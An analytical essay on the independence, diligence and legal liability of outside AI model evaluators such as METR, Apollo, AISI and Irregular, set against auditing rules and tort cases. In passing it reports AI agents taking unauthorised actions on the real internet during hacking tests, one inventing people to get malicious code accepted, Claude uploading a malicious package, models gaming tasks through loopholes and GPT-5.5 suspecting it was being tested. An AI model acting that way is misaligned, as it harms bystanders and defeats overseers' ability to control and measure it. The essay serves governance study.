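METR's work shows how the need for access can affect an evaluation. In early 2026 it ran a pilot that assessed the risk of losing control of AI models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, according to its law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026). The pilot resulted in the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. METR's terms let a company withdraw without readers knowing, so they could not tell from the report whether a fifth company had joined and left. METR also admitted that its need for good relations with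 the companies had shaped some of its judgement calls.

METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and it may have needed the silent exit to get four rivals to take part at all. By contrast, a listed American company that dismisses its auditor must announce the change within four business days and disclose recent disagreements over the accounts. The auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's version, which makes it much riskier to fire an auditor for being difficult.

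An evaluator could create a similar deterrent by announcing every refusal, but METR's confidentiality rules make this difficult. METR treats its relationships with developers as confidential to varying degrees, and warns its staff that even confirming they don't have access to something can reveal information. The rules are a reasonable way to protect secrets, but they also mean that an outsider who sees no METR report on a new model often can't tell whether the developer refused, METR was busy, or the two never spoke.

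### Who decides what gets published

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) asked developers which publication terms they give evaluators. The options ranged from letting evaluators publish without approval once the model is out, to letting the company review and possibly redact the report, to having the company publish the report itself. Depending on the terms, the same tests could give the public quite different amounts of information.

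OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts. Suppose an evaluator tests an unreleased OpenAI model and discovers that it hides its mistakes from users. Under one excerpt, the evaluator may publish research on this if the use isn't commercial, the text discloses no confidential information without permission, and OpenAI has approved it in writing.

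"Confidential information" turns out to be very broad. It includes unreleased models, everything they produce, and any work that the evaluator creates by using them. The evaluator's own discovery is therefore confidential at first. This restriction falls away if OpenAI releases the model, but the requirement for written approval remains. If OpenAI decides to use the model only inside the company, the discovery might never come out. Another clause makes the terms of the contract itself confidential, so an evaluator might not be free to tell readers what it had agreed to. (OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the excerpts.)

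Another excerpt, apparently from a different type of agreement, is less restrictive. Most secrecy obligations end after two years, but not those covering trade secrets, and researchers can include results from a model's public version in non-commercial publications.

OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists reports by METR and Apollo that were published after such a review. It also offers every assessor payment that doesn't depend on the results, though some decline it. These are decent practices, but the approval clause doesn't specify the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse, so the evaluator depends on OpenAI's good faith or on some protection elsewhere in the contract. Readers also can't tell how many reports, if any, OpenAI has held back.

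In its September 2026 letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for much narrower limits. Developers would have a fixed time to request redactions, and could do so only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. They would also let evaluators speak directly to their boards. Anthropic's October announcement goes some way towards this, since METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise proposes public reports, each testing a specific safety claim by the developer. This would bring Apollo's work closer to an auditor's opinion.

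Evaluators also withhold information for their own reasons. Apollo starts each new project at its highest level of secrecy and requires a good argument for lowering it, because a method for bringing out dangerous behaviour could help an attacker. METR tells its staff to base comments about developers on public information, and to avoid sweeping claims, such as that a developer is nowhere near a certain capability, except in official communications. METR's researchers may therefore know considerably more about a company than they can tell a journalist.

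The government institutes also publish selectively. In late 2024 they released joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The UK institute (AISI) also reports on broad trends in misuse, societal effects and autonomous systems. But either institute may run tests that it doesn't publish, so the lack of a report on a model doesn't mean that the model did well.

Accountants differ less from AI evaluators in this respect than one might expect. A listed company has to publish its audit opinion and can't edit it. A company that commissions a SOC 2 report can't edit the opinion either, but it can withhold the report if the opinion is bad.

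### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to set a minimum for all this. Its standard, AEF-1, came out on 4 December 2025, according to the list of publications in Transluce's *Governance* (Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it). AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. Three of its clauses deal with independence in particular:

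- **Clause 2.2:** The developer must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- **Clause 2.3:** The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it.
- **Clause 2.4:** The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. Its numbered questions cover, among other things, shares in AI companies and whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

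Clause 2.4 requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest that the accountants' rules would often require them to eliminate. Under those rules, for example, an accounting firm can't keep shares in an audit client even if it discloses them.

Bak-Coleman argues that the questions also miss obvious cases. They ask about current jobs, but not about a job that ended last month or an offer that arrived this morning. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Clause 2.2 covers control by the developer under evaluation, but not by one of its rivals. Goodfire, one of the four assessors that OpenAI chose in November, had received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it, but could go ahead and assess Anthropic's competitor. (Bak-Coleman is careful to add that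 nothing public shows whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.)

Some of these gaps are in the checklist more than in the standard. An evaluator who read clause 2.4 honestly would surely disclose a job offer from the developer as a potential conflict, even if the checklist didn't ask about it. But evaluators write their own answers and no oversight board inspects them, so a badly drafted question matters more than it would in a financial audit.

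Bak-Coleman's most serious objection is that AEF-1 does not deal with evaluators' hope of future access. An evaluator can truthfully report having no shares, fee or second job and still worry that the developer won't invite it back.

### Friends, former employers and job offers

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges quotes this and argues that METR's staff would probably have to recuse themselves under the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit someone they have lived with or dated.

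The SEC's auditor independence rules specifically cover relatives such as spouses, partners who live as spouses, parents, children and siblings, and mostly apply when the relative has an important financial role at the client. Former partners, housemates and friends fall under the general test of whether an informed outsider would doubt the auditor's impartiality. Some of METR's staff might pass that test and others might not, but outsiders don't have enough information to tell which.

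One of the evaluators on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, according to Bak-Coleman, who cites METR's own disclosures. METR answered "no" to the AEF-1 question about simultaneous employment, which was literally true. Under the AICPA's code, an accountant in this position must tell the firm at once and stop working on the engagement until the talks are over. Disclosing the talks was much better than staying silent, but a reader still has to wonder whether the evaluator would have argued as hard for a conclusion Anthropic didn't want.

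Bak-Coleman also mentions a METR researcher who left OpenAI and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The accountants' rules are less strict about this, and allow a firm to hire a client's former employee if that person stays out of audits of the period in which they worked for the client. The researcher had left by September 2025, so meeting this condition would depend largely on whether the report assessed anything that OpenAI did before then.

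*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), an earlier post by Bak-Coleman, describes how the same people appear across the Forum's twelve member organisations. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to Transluce. He also co-founded AIUC, the start-up behind the AIUC-1 certificate. Such links don't tie METR to a developer, but they do mean that an evaluator asked to review another's work may be reviewing the work of friends.

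Government staff face firmer rules about changing jobs. A CAISI employee who evaluated a company while negotiating for a job there would generally be committing a federal crime, unless officials had granted a waiver. British civil servants may need approval for a new job after they leave, and their department can impose a waiting period. But the institutes have also recruited from the developers. Very few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them learned by working on one. A complete ban on hiring developers' former employees would probably remove conflicts of interest but also exclude some of the best evaluators.

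### How each would do under the accountants' rules

The accountants' rules do not legally apply to any of these organisations, because none of them signs audit or attestation opinions. METR stated in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything. The table below shows roughly how each organisation would fare if the rules did apply.

| Rule | METR | Apollo Research | UK institute | CAISI |
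|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay doesn't depend on the findings | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No client provides too much of the fee income | Pass (no fees) | Unclear | Pass (no fees) | Pass (no fees) |
| No significant gifts from, or conflicting business with, the client | Probably fail (free tokens) | Unclear (Watcher) | Doubtful (wider government deals) | Unclear |
| No promotion of the client's interests | Pass | Pass | Doubtful | Fail for American developers |
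| Staff who discuss a job with the client step aside | Fail in one case | No published rule | Probably pass | Pass (federal law) |
| An outside body checks the assessor | Fail | Fail | Partly (Parliament and public auditors) | Partly (Congress and an inspector general) |

METR could fix two of its failures fairly easily. It could pay for the tokens it uses in its own research, or at least publish their value, and it could take people off an evaluation when they start talking to the developer about a job. Apollo most resembles an ordinary accounting firm, so the existing rules would fit it best, and it could settle one of the unclear entries by publishing its largest client's share of its income. CAISI's problem is harder to fix because the conflict is part of its official job.

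The table leaves out evaluators' dependence on developers for access to their models. Accountants have no rule on this kind of dependence and have never really needed one, because a listed company needs a clean audit opinion and can't get it if it refuses its auditor access. A developer, however, can release its model without giving METR access.

### Is it worse to depend on access than on fees?

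Evaluators arguably depend on developers more for access than for money. If OpenAI stopped paying Apollo, Apollo could look for other clients, donors or government grants, but if OpenAI stopped showing Apollo its unreleased models, nobody else could provide them. A common fund, one of the options in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), might free evaluators from relying on developers' fees, but it wouldn't give them access to any developer's unreleased models.

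An evaluator's dependence on access is also harder for readers to see than dependence on fees. Investors could look up the $52 million that Enron paid Andersen, but there is no comparable figure for how much METR would lose if Anthropic ended its access. The loss could be large, since access attracts donors and good researchers and is the reason people read METR's reports on unreleased models.

One reply is that Apollo and METR both need developers to give them access, but Apollo also needs developers to pay it. By refusing fees, METR removes one source of pressure without increasing the other. METR's staff also know that donors will still pay their salaries if a developer is angry with them, which must make it easier to write something the developer won't like.

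Under the White House Accord, developers also need evaluators, and a company that dropped METR after a critical report would seem to have something to hide. This protects METR only if people find out, and both the silent exit and METR's confidentiality rules make that less likely. A developer could also satisfy the Accord by hiring a less demanding firm.

Dependence on access seems to be the harder of the two problems to solve, though no study has measured which one distorts findings more. METR's admission about good relations is perhaps the best evidence, because METR takes no money from the companies it assessed and the admission concerned judgement calls, the part of an evaluation that outsiders are least able to check.

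## What counts as careful work in a model evaluation?

An evaluator with no conflicts of interest can still give a model too little time or misread a score. Calling that work careless requires a standard to compare it with. Inspectors can hold accountants to numbered paragraphs on due professional care, but evaluators have no equivalent.

### What the evaluator claims to be doing

METR clarified that it was not claiming to have audited anything, and specifically described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations. It did that work under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found and no formal agreement that the results would affect a release. METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper test. OpenAI did not let the team fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks), and the version OpenAI eventually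 released could handle longer texts and solved problems better than the versions the team had seen.

The disclaimer matters because the legal standard of care depends partly on what a person undertakes to do. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (2d.) § 299A Undertaking in Profession or Trade*, someone who provides a professional service must show the skill normal among members of that profession in good standing, unless they have represented that they have more or less. A surveyor who signs a full structural report undertakes more than one who agrees to look round a friend's house for ten minutes, so the second surveyor has a better excuse for not checking the attic if the roof later falls in.

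Working unpaid is a weaker excuse. In English law, as the law firm Kingsley Napley explains, a duty of care can arise when someone with a special skill undertakes to use it and another person relies on them, even if nobody pays. METR's refusal of fees therefore wouldn't by itself rule out a duty of care. Calling the work a pilot wouldn't excuse every mistake either, since readers can still expect the evaluator to count the failures correctly and describe the model it tested.

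METR has also become bolder in describing its own work. Its *Progress Report* (2026) calls the Frontier Risk Report "the most rigorous independent assessment" of catastrophic risks from AI development so far. But the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) warns that the pilot behind it "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Both statements could be true, because a study can use rigorous methods while the companies control what the evaluators see. In a lawsuit, the claimant would presumably cite the first statement, and METR would cite the second in its defense.

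### Written guidance that binds nobody

The most official guide is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which government institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed in July 2026. It is for outside evaluators who test models with existing sets of questions and let software, often another AI model, grade the answers. *Best Practice* says evaluators should write down what they want to measure, check that the questions measure it, record the model version and settings, and keep full logs. They should also compare a sample of the software's grades with human ones.

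The guide leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of AI agents, studies of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. That excludes most of the work METR and Apollo are known for. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will pay particular attention to agents next.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a narrower standard for reports on chemical and biological question sets. The team that wrote it consulted 23 experts and includes people who work at METR and SecureBio. Its 28 criteria cover whether a report gives outsiders enough detail. They don't cover the quality of the test itself, so a report on a bad test could still get a perfect score.

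Outsiders can at least check a published report against STREAM. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti did this in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found seven criteria that none of the three reports met. For example, no report included a sample question or fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities. The developers published all three reports before STREAM existed, so the gaps show what was customary in spring 2025, not that anyone broke a rule.

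OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (29 May 2026) recommends that a report state which claim the test supports, exactly which system the evaluator tested, how much computing effort the model got, and how the evaluator looked for misleading results. This is mostly good advice, but it comes from a company whose models the evaluators test. OpenAI also asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, on the grounds that users will probably rely on the same interface. OpenAI could make the playbook binding by writing it into evaluators' contracts, but the company would then decide whether its own evaluators had been careful.

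The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes its members' practices in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It says a good assessment needs rigorous methods, relevant expertise, suitable access and tight security. The report presents these as "current and emerging practices rather than prescribed standards" and adds that no such standards yet exist. An evaluator accused of negligence in 2025 could quote that statement in their defence.

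None of the four guides is binding, and no inspector checks whether evaluators follow them. The same is largely true of AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard. In the earlier example, an assessor tried 50 undisguised requests in English and announced that the chemical-weapons filter worked. The start-up that relied on this would get little help from the network's guide or STREAM, because neither covers attacks on safeguards. Its best written evidence of carelessness would come from the developers, in OpenAI's advice to use the strongest credible attack and the Forum's suggestions of long conversations and alternative notations for chemicals.

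### Where the judgement comes in

To find out the most a model can do, an evaluator has to help it do well. According to OpenAI, when the UK institute raised the budget on a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million could have reported every result accurately and still badly underestimated the model. OpenAI recommends calling such a score a lower bound.

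Helping the model too much causes the opposite error. If an evaluator keeps rewording the instructions until the model does well on a particular set of questions, the score may be a poor guide to how it does on others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using 70–80% of the questions for these adjustments and reporting results only on the rest. It calls failing to keep the two sets apart one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work.

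The answer format can change an evaluation's conclusion. OpenAI gave o3 and an older model, o1, a virology test in which they picked one correct answer from several, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which made the test, later asked the models to identify every correct answer, which is harder. Reed and colleagues report that o3 then scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden a real improvement from o1 to o3. Still, calling OpenAI's evaluation careless would be harsh, because OpenAI had disclosed the format and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards.

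Models sometimes get credit without doing the task. METR's first results for GPT-5.4 suggested it could handle software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting loopholes, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An evaluator who had published the first figure without reading the transcripts would have made a serious mistake that a competent colleague could easily identify.

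A model may also have seen the questions during training. METR (2026) checked for this by removing the public tasks, about 15% of its collection. Most models' results hardly changed, but the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The METR researcher suspects that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at the kind of optimisation problem found in several of the public tasks. This seems plausible, though the explanation rests partly on Anthropic's word.

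It is much less clear what an evaluator should do about a model that realises it is taking a test. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by suggesting that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% of samples without the incentive. The network's guide tells evaluators to report such suspicions, but warns that a model may have them without expressing them. Nobody has a reliable way to measure these unexpressed suspicions.

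Evaluators often have to make these checks in a hurry. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that one of its standard evaluations takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 runs should need only about a day, but equipment breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people review suspicious successes. If a developer allows five days, the evaluator has to drop something. A careful evaluator would report what it dropped and might refuse to draw a conclusion. Under STREAM, developers should disclose how long they allowed for interpreting the results before release.

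Finally, the tested model may differ from the one that customers use, as happened with GPT-4. This can also happen by accident, when a company that hosts a model compresses it to save money or sets it up wrongly. The evaluator may see only a disappointing average score. The network's guide suggests doing a trial run and comparing scores with those that others have published.

### A 20% error and its repair

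In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its best-known measurement, the time horizon, or the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR gives a model about 230 tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model should complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

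METR's software was supposed to choose the h and β that best matched the results, but it also penalized large values of β, which made every curve a little too shallow. The strongest models succeed at most of the tasks, so their results provide little evidence of where the curve falls to 50%. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which exaggerated these models' time horizons. Removing the penalty's effect lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

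METR recorded the correction in a dated list of changes on its website. It had already made its analysis code and raw results public. A researcher explained the mistake and looked for others. METR also repairs its tasks. It had removed 15 of the 170 in January and revised 53.

It is hard to say whether the mistake was negligent. Penalties of this kind are common in machine learning, where they stop a model from fitting noise, and METR had never claimed much precision. Its January time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The researcher also found that other reasonable curves would lower recent results by up to 35%, a larger change than the mistake caused. But the mistake systematically inflated the results of the strongest models, and wide error bars don't excuse that.

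An opposing expert witness could also attack the corrected method. When the researcher tested how well each curve predicted results on tasks not used to fit it, a version with the same β for every model did best, but METR still gives each model its own β. METR could reply that several curves, including its own, performed about as well, and careful statisticians can probably differ on this sort of choice.

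No disciplinary body made METR do any of this. If an accounting firm learns that it signed an opinion on incorrect accounts, PCAOB rules require it to take steps to stop people relying on the opinion. METR has no such duty, and someone who had copied February's figure into a presentation would have learned of the change only by checking. But an outsider can rerun METR's calculations, whereas an auditor's files are confidential. Still, this kind of correction depends on the evaluator wanting to find its own mistakes, or at least publishing enough for others to find them, and a less open evaluator could have kept the penalty in its software for years.

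### When the whole industry is careless

Without binding rules, a court would probably start with custom, meaning what other evaluators normally do. A claimant can argue that the evaluator skipped a check its peers make, and the evaluator can argue that nobody makes it. Experts would testify about normal practice, and either side could produce guides to model evaluation as evidence. Even a rarely followed guide can show that evaluators knew about a precaution and could have taken it.

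Custom is only evidence of reasonable care, however. The classic American case on its limits concerns two tugboats, the Montrose and the Hooper. In March 1928 they were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. An evening radio forecast had predicted stronger winds, and the tugs could have sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater, as several others did. Neither tug had a working radio, because the crews' private sets were out of order and only one tug line supplied radios to its boats.

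In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable anyway, because adequate radios were cheap and reasonably reliable. In a passage reprinted in Whitney's *Case brief*, Hand accepted that common practice is usually a fair measure of care, but wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", so the courts make the final decision about what care requires.

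Judges rarely use this power. In a 1972 opinion excerpted in the legal database vLex, a federal court in Ohio read the case narrowly, to mean that courts override an industry's custom only when later technology has made it negligent. American courts defer even more to established professions, and in medicine, custom has traditionally set the standard. One exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which Washington's highest court found eye doctors negligent for not giving a 32-year-old a simple glaucoma test, although their profession didn't routinely test people under 40.

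Evaluators can't count on courts to defer to their customary practice as much as they would to a profession's. Evaluators have no licence, no required training and no agreed body of peers in good standing, so a judge may treat them less like doctors and more like the tug owners in The T.J. Hooper, whose industry's custom didn't settle whether they had taken enough care.

The UK institute has since described a failure that looks a little like the missing radios. In July 2026 it gave AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with open internet access and the developers' anti-hacking filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action on the real internet. One tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

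AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) notes that this way of testing had been common practice. But the institute already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and it admits it was too slow to revisit an old judgement about the risk as models improved. A court that followed Hand could find that the precaution was available and the institute knew how to use it. The institute could answer that a real attacker has internet access, so a restricted test may underestimate the danger. It could also argue that it had never seen a model target real people in this way.

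A second case that month is harder to defend. Irregular, a security company, told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but its setup error had given them access. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, and a model broke into that site. OpenAI (2026) has promised to review how it handles outside testing, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* announces a white paper on running such tests securely. An evaluator who now gives a hacking agent open internet access with nobody watching will find it much harder to defend this as customary practice.

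### What is settled enough to count

A practice is easier to treat as part of ordinary care if several groups recommend it independently. The table compares the network's guide, the STREAM checklist and OpenAI's playbook. (The Forum's principles are too general to include.)

| Practice | Network guide | STREAM | OpenAI playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the model and settings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
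| State which safeguards were on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explain how the test drew out the model's ability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report statistical uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Check for contamination | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Check for cheating by the model | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Keep adjustment and final questions separate | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Set out beforehand what would disprove the conclusion | Partly | Yes | Not listed |

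An evaluator who ignored the first three practices without a good reason, such as security, would have trouble finding a respectable expert to defend the omission. The same is probably true of failing to report uncertainty, which any trained scientist would expect to see, and of failing to check for cheating in tests of agents. METR's experience with GPT-5.4 shows how much such cheating can matter. Keeping the final questions separate appears in only one guide, but the rule is so basic in machine learning that a court would probably accept it too.

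There is much less agreement on how much effort an evaluation requires. All three guides call for the evaluator to describe how it elicited the model's abilities, but none specifies how much computing is enough, and the network lists as an open question whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice. There is also no accepted minimum for how long an evaluator should have access to the model, and no agreed way to adjust a score when the model appears to recognize that it is being tested. For studies of whether a model would deceive or disobey, the basic method is in dispute, and OpenAI's playbook deliberately excludes them. An evaluator that explains its choices on these questions is probably safe from a charge of carelessness, even if those choices turn out badly.

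The last row of the table covers the practice where a court is most likely to find the whole field too lax. The network's glossary calls it best practice to agree on the methods before testing begins, and STREAM calls for reports to state what result would prove the conclusion wrong. Reed and colleagues found no concrete statement of this kind in any of the three reports they read. Writing one might take an afternoon, and it would make it harder for an evaluator to decide after seeing a worrying score that it had never mattered much. New models can surprise evaluators, who will sometimes have good reasons to depart from the plan, but they can publish those reasons too.

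## Could a model evaluator be held liable today?

A model evaluator could probably be held liable today in some circumstances, but as of early December 2026 there is no known lawsuit against one for careless work.

The lawsuits so far have targeted developers. In September a non-profit called LASST sued OpenAI in a California court over a July cyberattack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California's attorney general also sued, alleging that agents escaped OpenAI's control more than 80 times (IBTimes UK, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). Another case, against four US agencies, does involve government testing, but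 the non-profit that brought it wants details of a secret testing framework, not damages for bad tests (TechRadar, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*).

Any view of a model evaluator's liability must be inferred from older cases about other trades, including cases about people who approved shoes, fire extinguishers, ships and breast implants.

### A test that harms a bystander

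The easiest claim to imagine is over harm caused by the testing itself, rather than by a wrong report. Irregular, the security company whose setup error let an OpenAI model break into a real website, had the same problem with Anthropic and Meta. According to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Anthropic's Claude compromised three real organisations using basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. In one case, Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it.

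The owner of one of those systems wouldn't need to have read or relied on an evaluation. It could argue that Irregular set up a dangerous exercise and failed to contain it. Irregular might answer that the developer shared responsibility for the setup, and Anthropic has described a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. That could spread the blame, but it wouldn't necessarily clear Irregular.

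Irregular stressed that no model had escaped a sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain a test, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment Configuration and Evidence* (2026) warns against confusing escapes with other bad behaviour. This distinction weakens Irregular's legal position, though it may help its reputation.

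A model that gets past well-built defences may do something nobody could have foreseen, but leaving an internet connection open is an ordinary mistake that somebody should have caught.

The victim's loss might be harder to establish. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, and they disagree about whether corrupted data or a week of staff time counts as damage to property. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue, but it requires intentional access, so it is poorly suited to accidents. Irregular could afford to pay some damages, since it raised $80 million in 2025. Neither Irregular nor the three developers told Martin whether any victim was considering legal action.

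### A reader who loses money

Suppose METR publishes a report that wrongly describes a model as unable to carry out long tasks unsupervised. An insurer relies on the report, prices a policy too low and loses $5 million. METR took no fee and has never heard of the insurer.

The fact that METR wasn't paid a fee probably wouldn't decide the case. Section 552, the American test for negligent misrepresentation, covers information that someone supplies in the course of their business, profession or employment, or in a transaction in which they have a financial interest. Publishing evaluations is METR's regular work, and its staff draw salaries for it. Being a charity wouldn't help METR much, because California abolished charities' general immunity from negligence claims in 1951.

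The size of METR's audience is a much better defence. METR describes its purpose as publishing research and assessments "so that the public, governments, and companies can make informed decisions". That audience is far broader than the limited group of readers that section 552 requires. In *Jaillet v. Cashman* (1921), an investor sold shares after the Dow Jones news ticker misreported a Supreme Court decision on tax. The New York court dismissed his claim, treating the ticker service like a newspaper, which owes no duty of care to each member of the public who reads it. The insurer would probably lose for the same reason, and an English court applying *Caparo* would probably agree.

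An Australian case may help the insurer. The rating agency Standard & Poor's gave its top grade, AAA, to a complicated investment designed by the bank ABN Amro. Several local councils in New South Wales bought it and lost nearly all the money they invested. In *ABN AMRO v Bathurst Regional Council* (2014), an appeal court held that the agency owed the councils a duty even though it had no contract with them and didn't know their names. The agency had used ABN Amro's figure for market volatility without checking it, and the figure was far too low. An evaluator who accepts a developer's word about which safeguards are switched on does something fairly similar.

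Still, Standard & Poor's graded one product for one type of buyer, at the seller's request. A METR report on a model's general abilities is not written for a particular type of buyer. The Australian reasoning fits better if a developer pays an evaluator to test a medical chatbot and both know that hospitals will get the report.

The claim is stronger still if the evaluator knows the particular customer. In *Otto Candies v. Nippon Kaiji Kyokai* (2003), a ship classification society, which inspects ships and certifies their condition, carelessly cleared a passenger vessel for a sale. It knew the buyer and knew that the sale depended on its certificate. A US appeals court upheld an award of about $329,000 for repairs. It is hard to see why the result should be different for an evaluator that carelessly writes a safety report on a chatbot in the same circumstances.

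### Shoes and fire extinguishers

Courts are more willing to find a duty when someone gets hurt. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, a 2023 paper, gives the example of an auditor who issues a clean opinion on the AI in a self-driving car that later crashes. It leaves open how far the auditor should be responsible.

In the United States, the starting point would be section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. It covers a person who undertakes, whether paid or unpaid, to provide a service to somebody else that they should recognise as necessary to protect third parties. If they do it carelessly and a third party suffers physical harm, they can be liable in any of three situations:

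- Their carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- They had taken over a duty that their client owed to the third party.
- The client or the third party relied on their work, and the harm resulted from that reliance.

In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), an extinguisher exploded and injured a man. Underwriters Laboratories, then a non-profit, had tested and approved the design. A federal court in Delaware relied on section 324A in refusing to dismiss the claim against the laboratory before trial. The man hadn't hired the laboratory, but people like him were the obvious beneficiaries of its work.

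Zayda Hanberry, the plaintiff in *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), was injured when she slipped on her kitchen floor in shoes she had bought. The shoes carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping*, a magazine that told readers it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were good ones. She alleged that its publisher, Hearst, had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly. A California appeals court let her sue for negligent misrepresentation because Hearst had lent its reputation to the shoes to encourage people to buy them and had profited from doing so. The court rejected strict liability, which would have made Hearst pay for a single badly made pair even if its testing had been careful.

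A certificate such as AIUC-1 closely resembles the *Good Housekeeping* seal, since companies display it to win customers. METR's reports are less like the seal because METR earns nothing when a developer sells more subscriptions. METR might therefore avoid liability under *Hanberry* but still face a claim under *Hempstead*.

Non-profits have lost such cases. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), a patient contracted HIV from a transfusion in 1984. The association, which wrote standards for blood banks and inspected the banks, had not recommended an available test that would have screened out some infected donors. New Jersey's highest court upheld a verdict that made the association 30% responsible. The case should worry anyone who writes testing standards for AI, because the association was held liable even though it didn't handle the blood itself.

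An injured person would still have trouble proving causation. Suppose an evaluator carelessly passes the chemical-weapons filter, and a terrorist uses the chatbot to make a nerve agent. The victims would have to show that a competent test would have found the weakness, that the developer would then have fixed it or delayed release, and that the terrorist couldn't have got the same help elsewhere. They would also have to persuade the court that a deliberate crime didn't break the chain of causation, even though the filter was meant to prevent that crime. For claims against METR under section 324A, I expect the hardest part to be showing that the developer would have acted on the result, because developers can ignore METR's advice.

 

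### Ships, aircraft and breast implants

English judges have reached opposite conclusions about two inspectors. In 1986 the *Nicholas H*, a cargo ship, developed a crack in its hull near Puerto Rico. A surveyor from Nippon Kaiji Kyokai, the society later sued in *Otto Candies*, first recommended permanent repairs in dry dock. The owners objected to the cost, and he let the ship sail after some temporary welding. The weld soon failed, and the ship sank with about $6 million of cargo. The cargo owners recovered only $500,000 from the shipowners, whose liability was limited by law, and sued the society for the rest.

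In 1995 the House of Lords held, by four votes to one, that the society owed the cargo owners no duty of care, even assuming that its surveyor had been careless. International rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, who both bought insurance on that basis. A new duty would have added another layer of insurance and disrupted this arrangement. Lord Steyn also gave weight to the society's role as a non-profit that promoted safety at sea, and worried that liability would make it more defensive.

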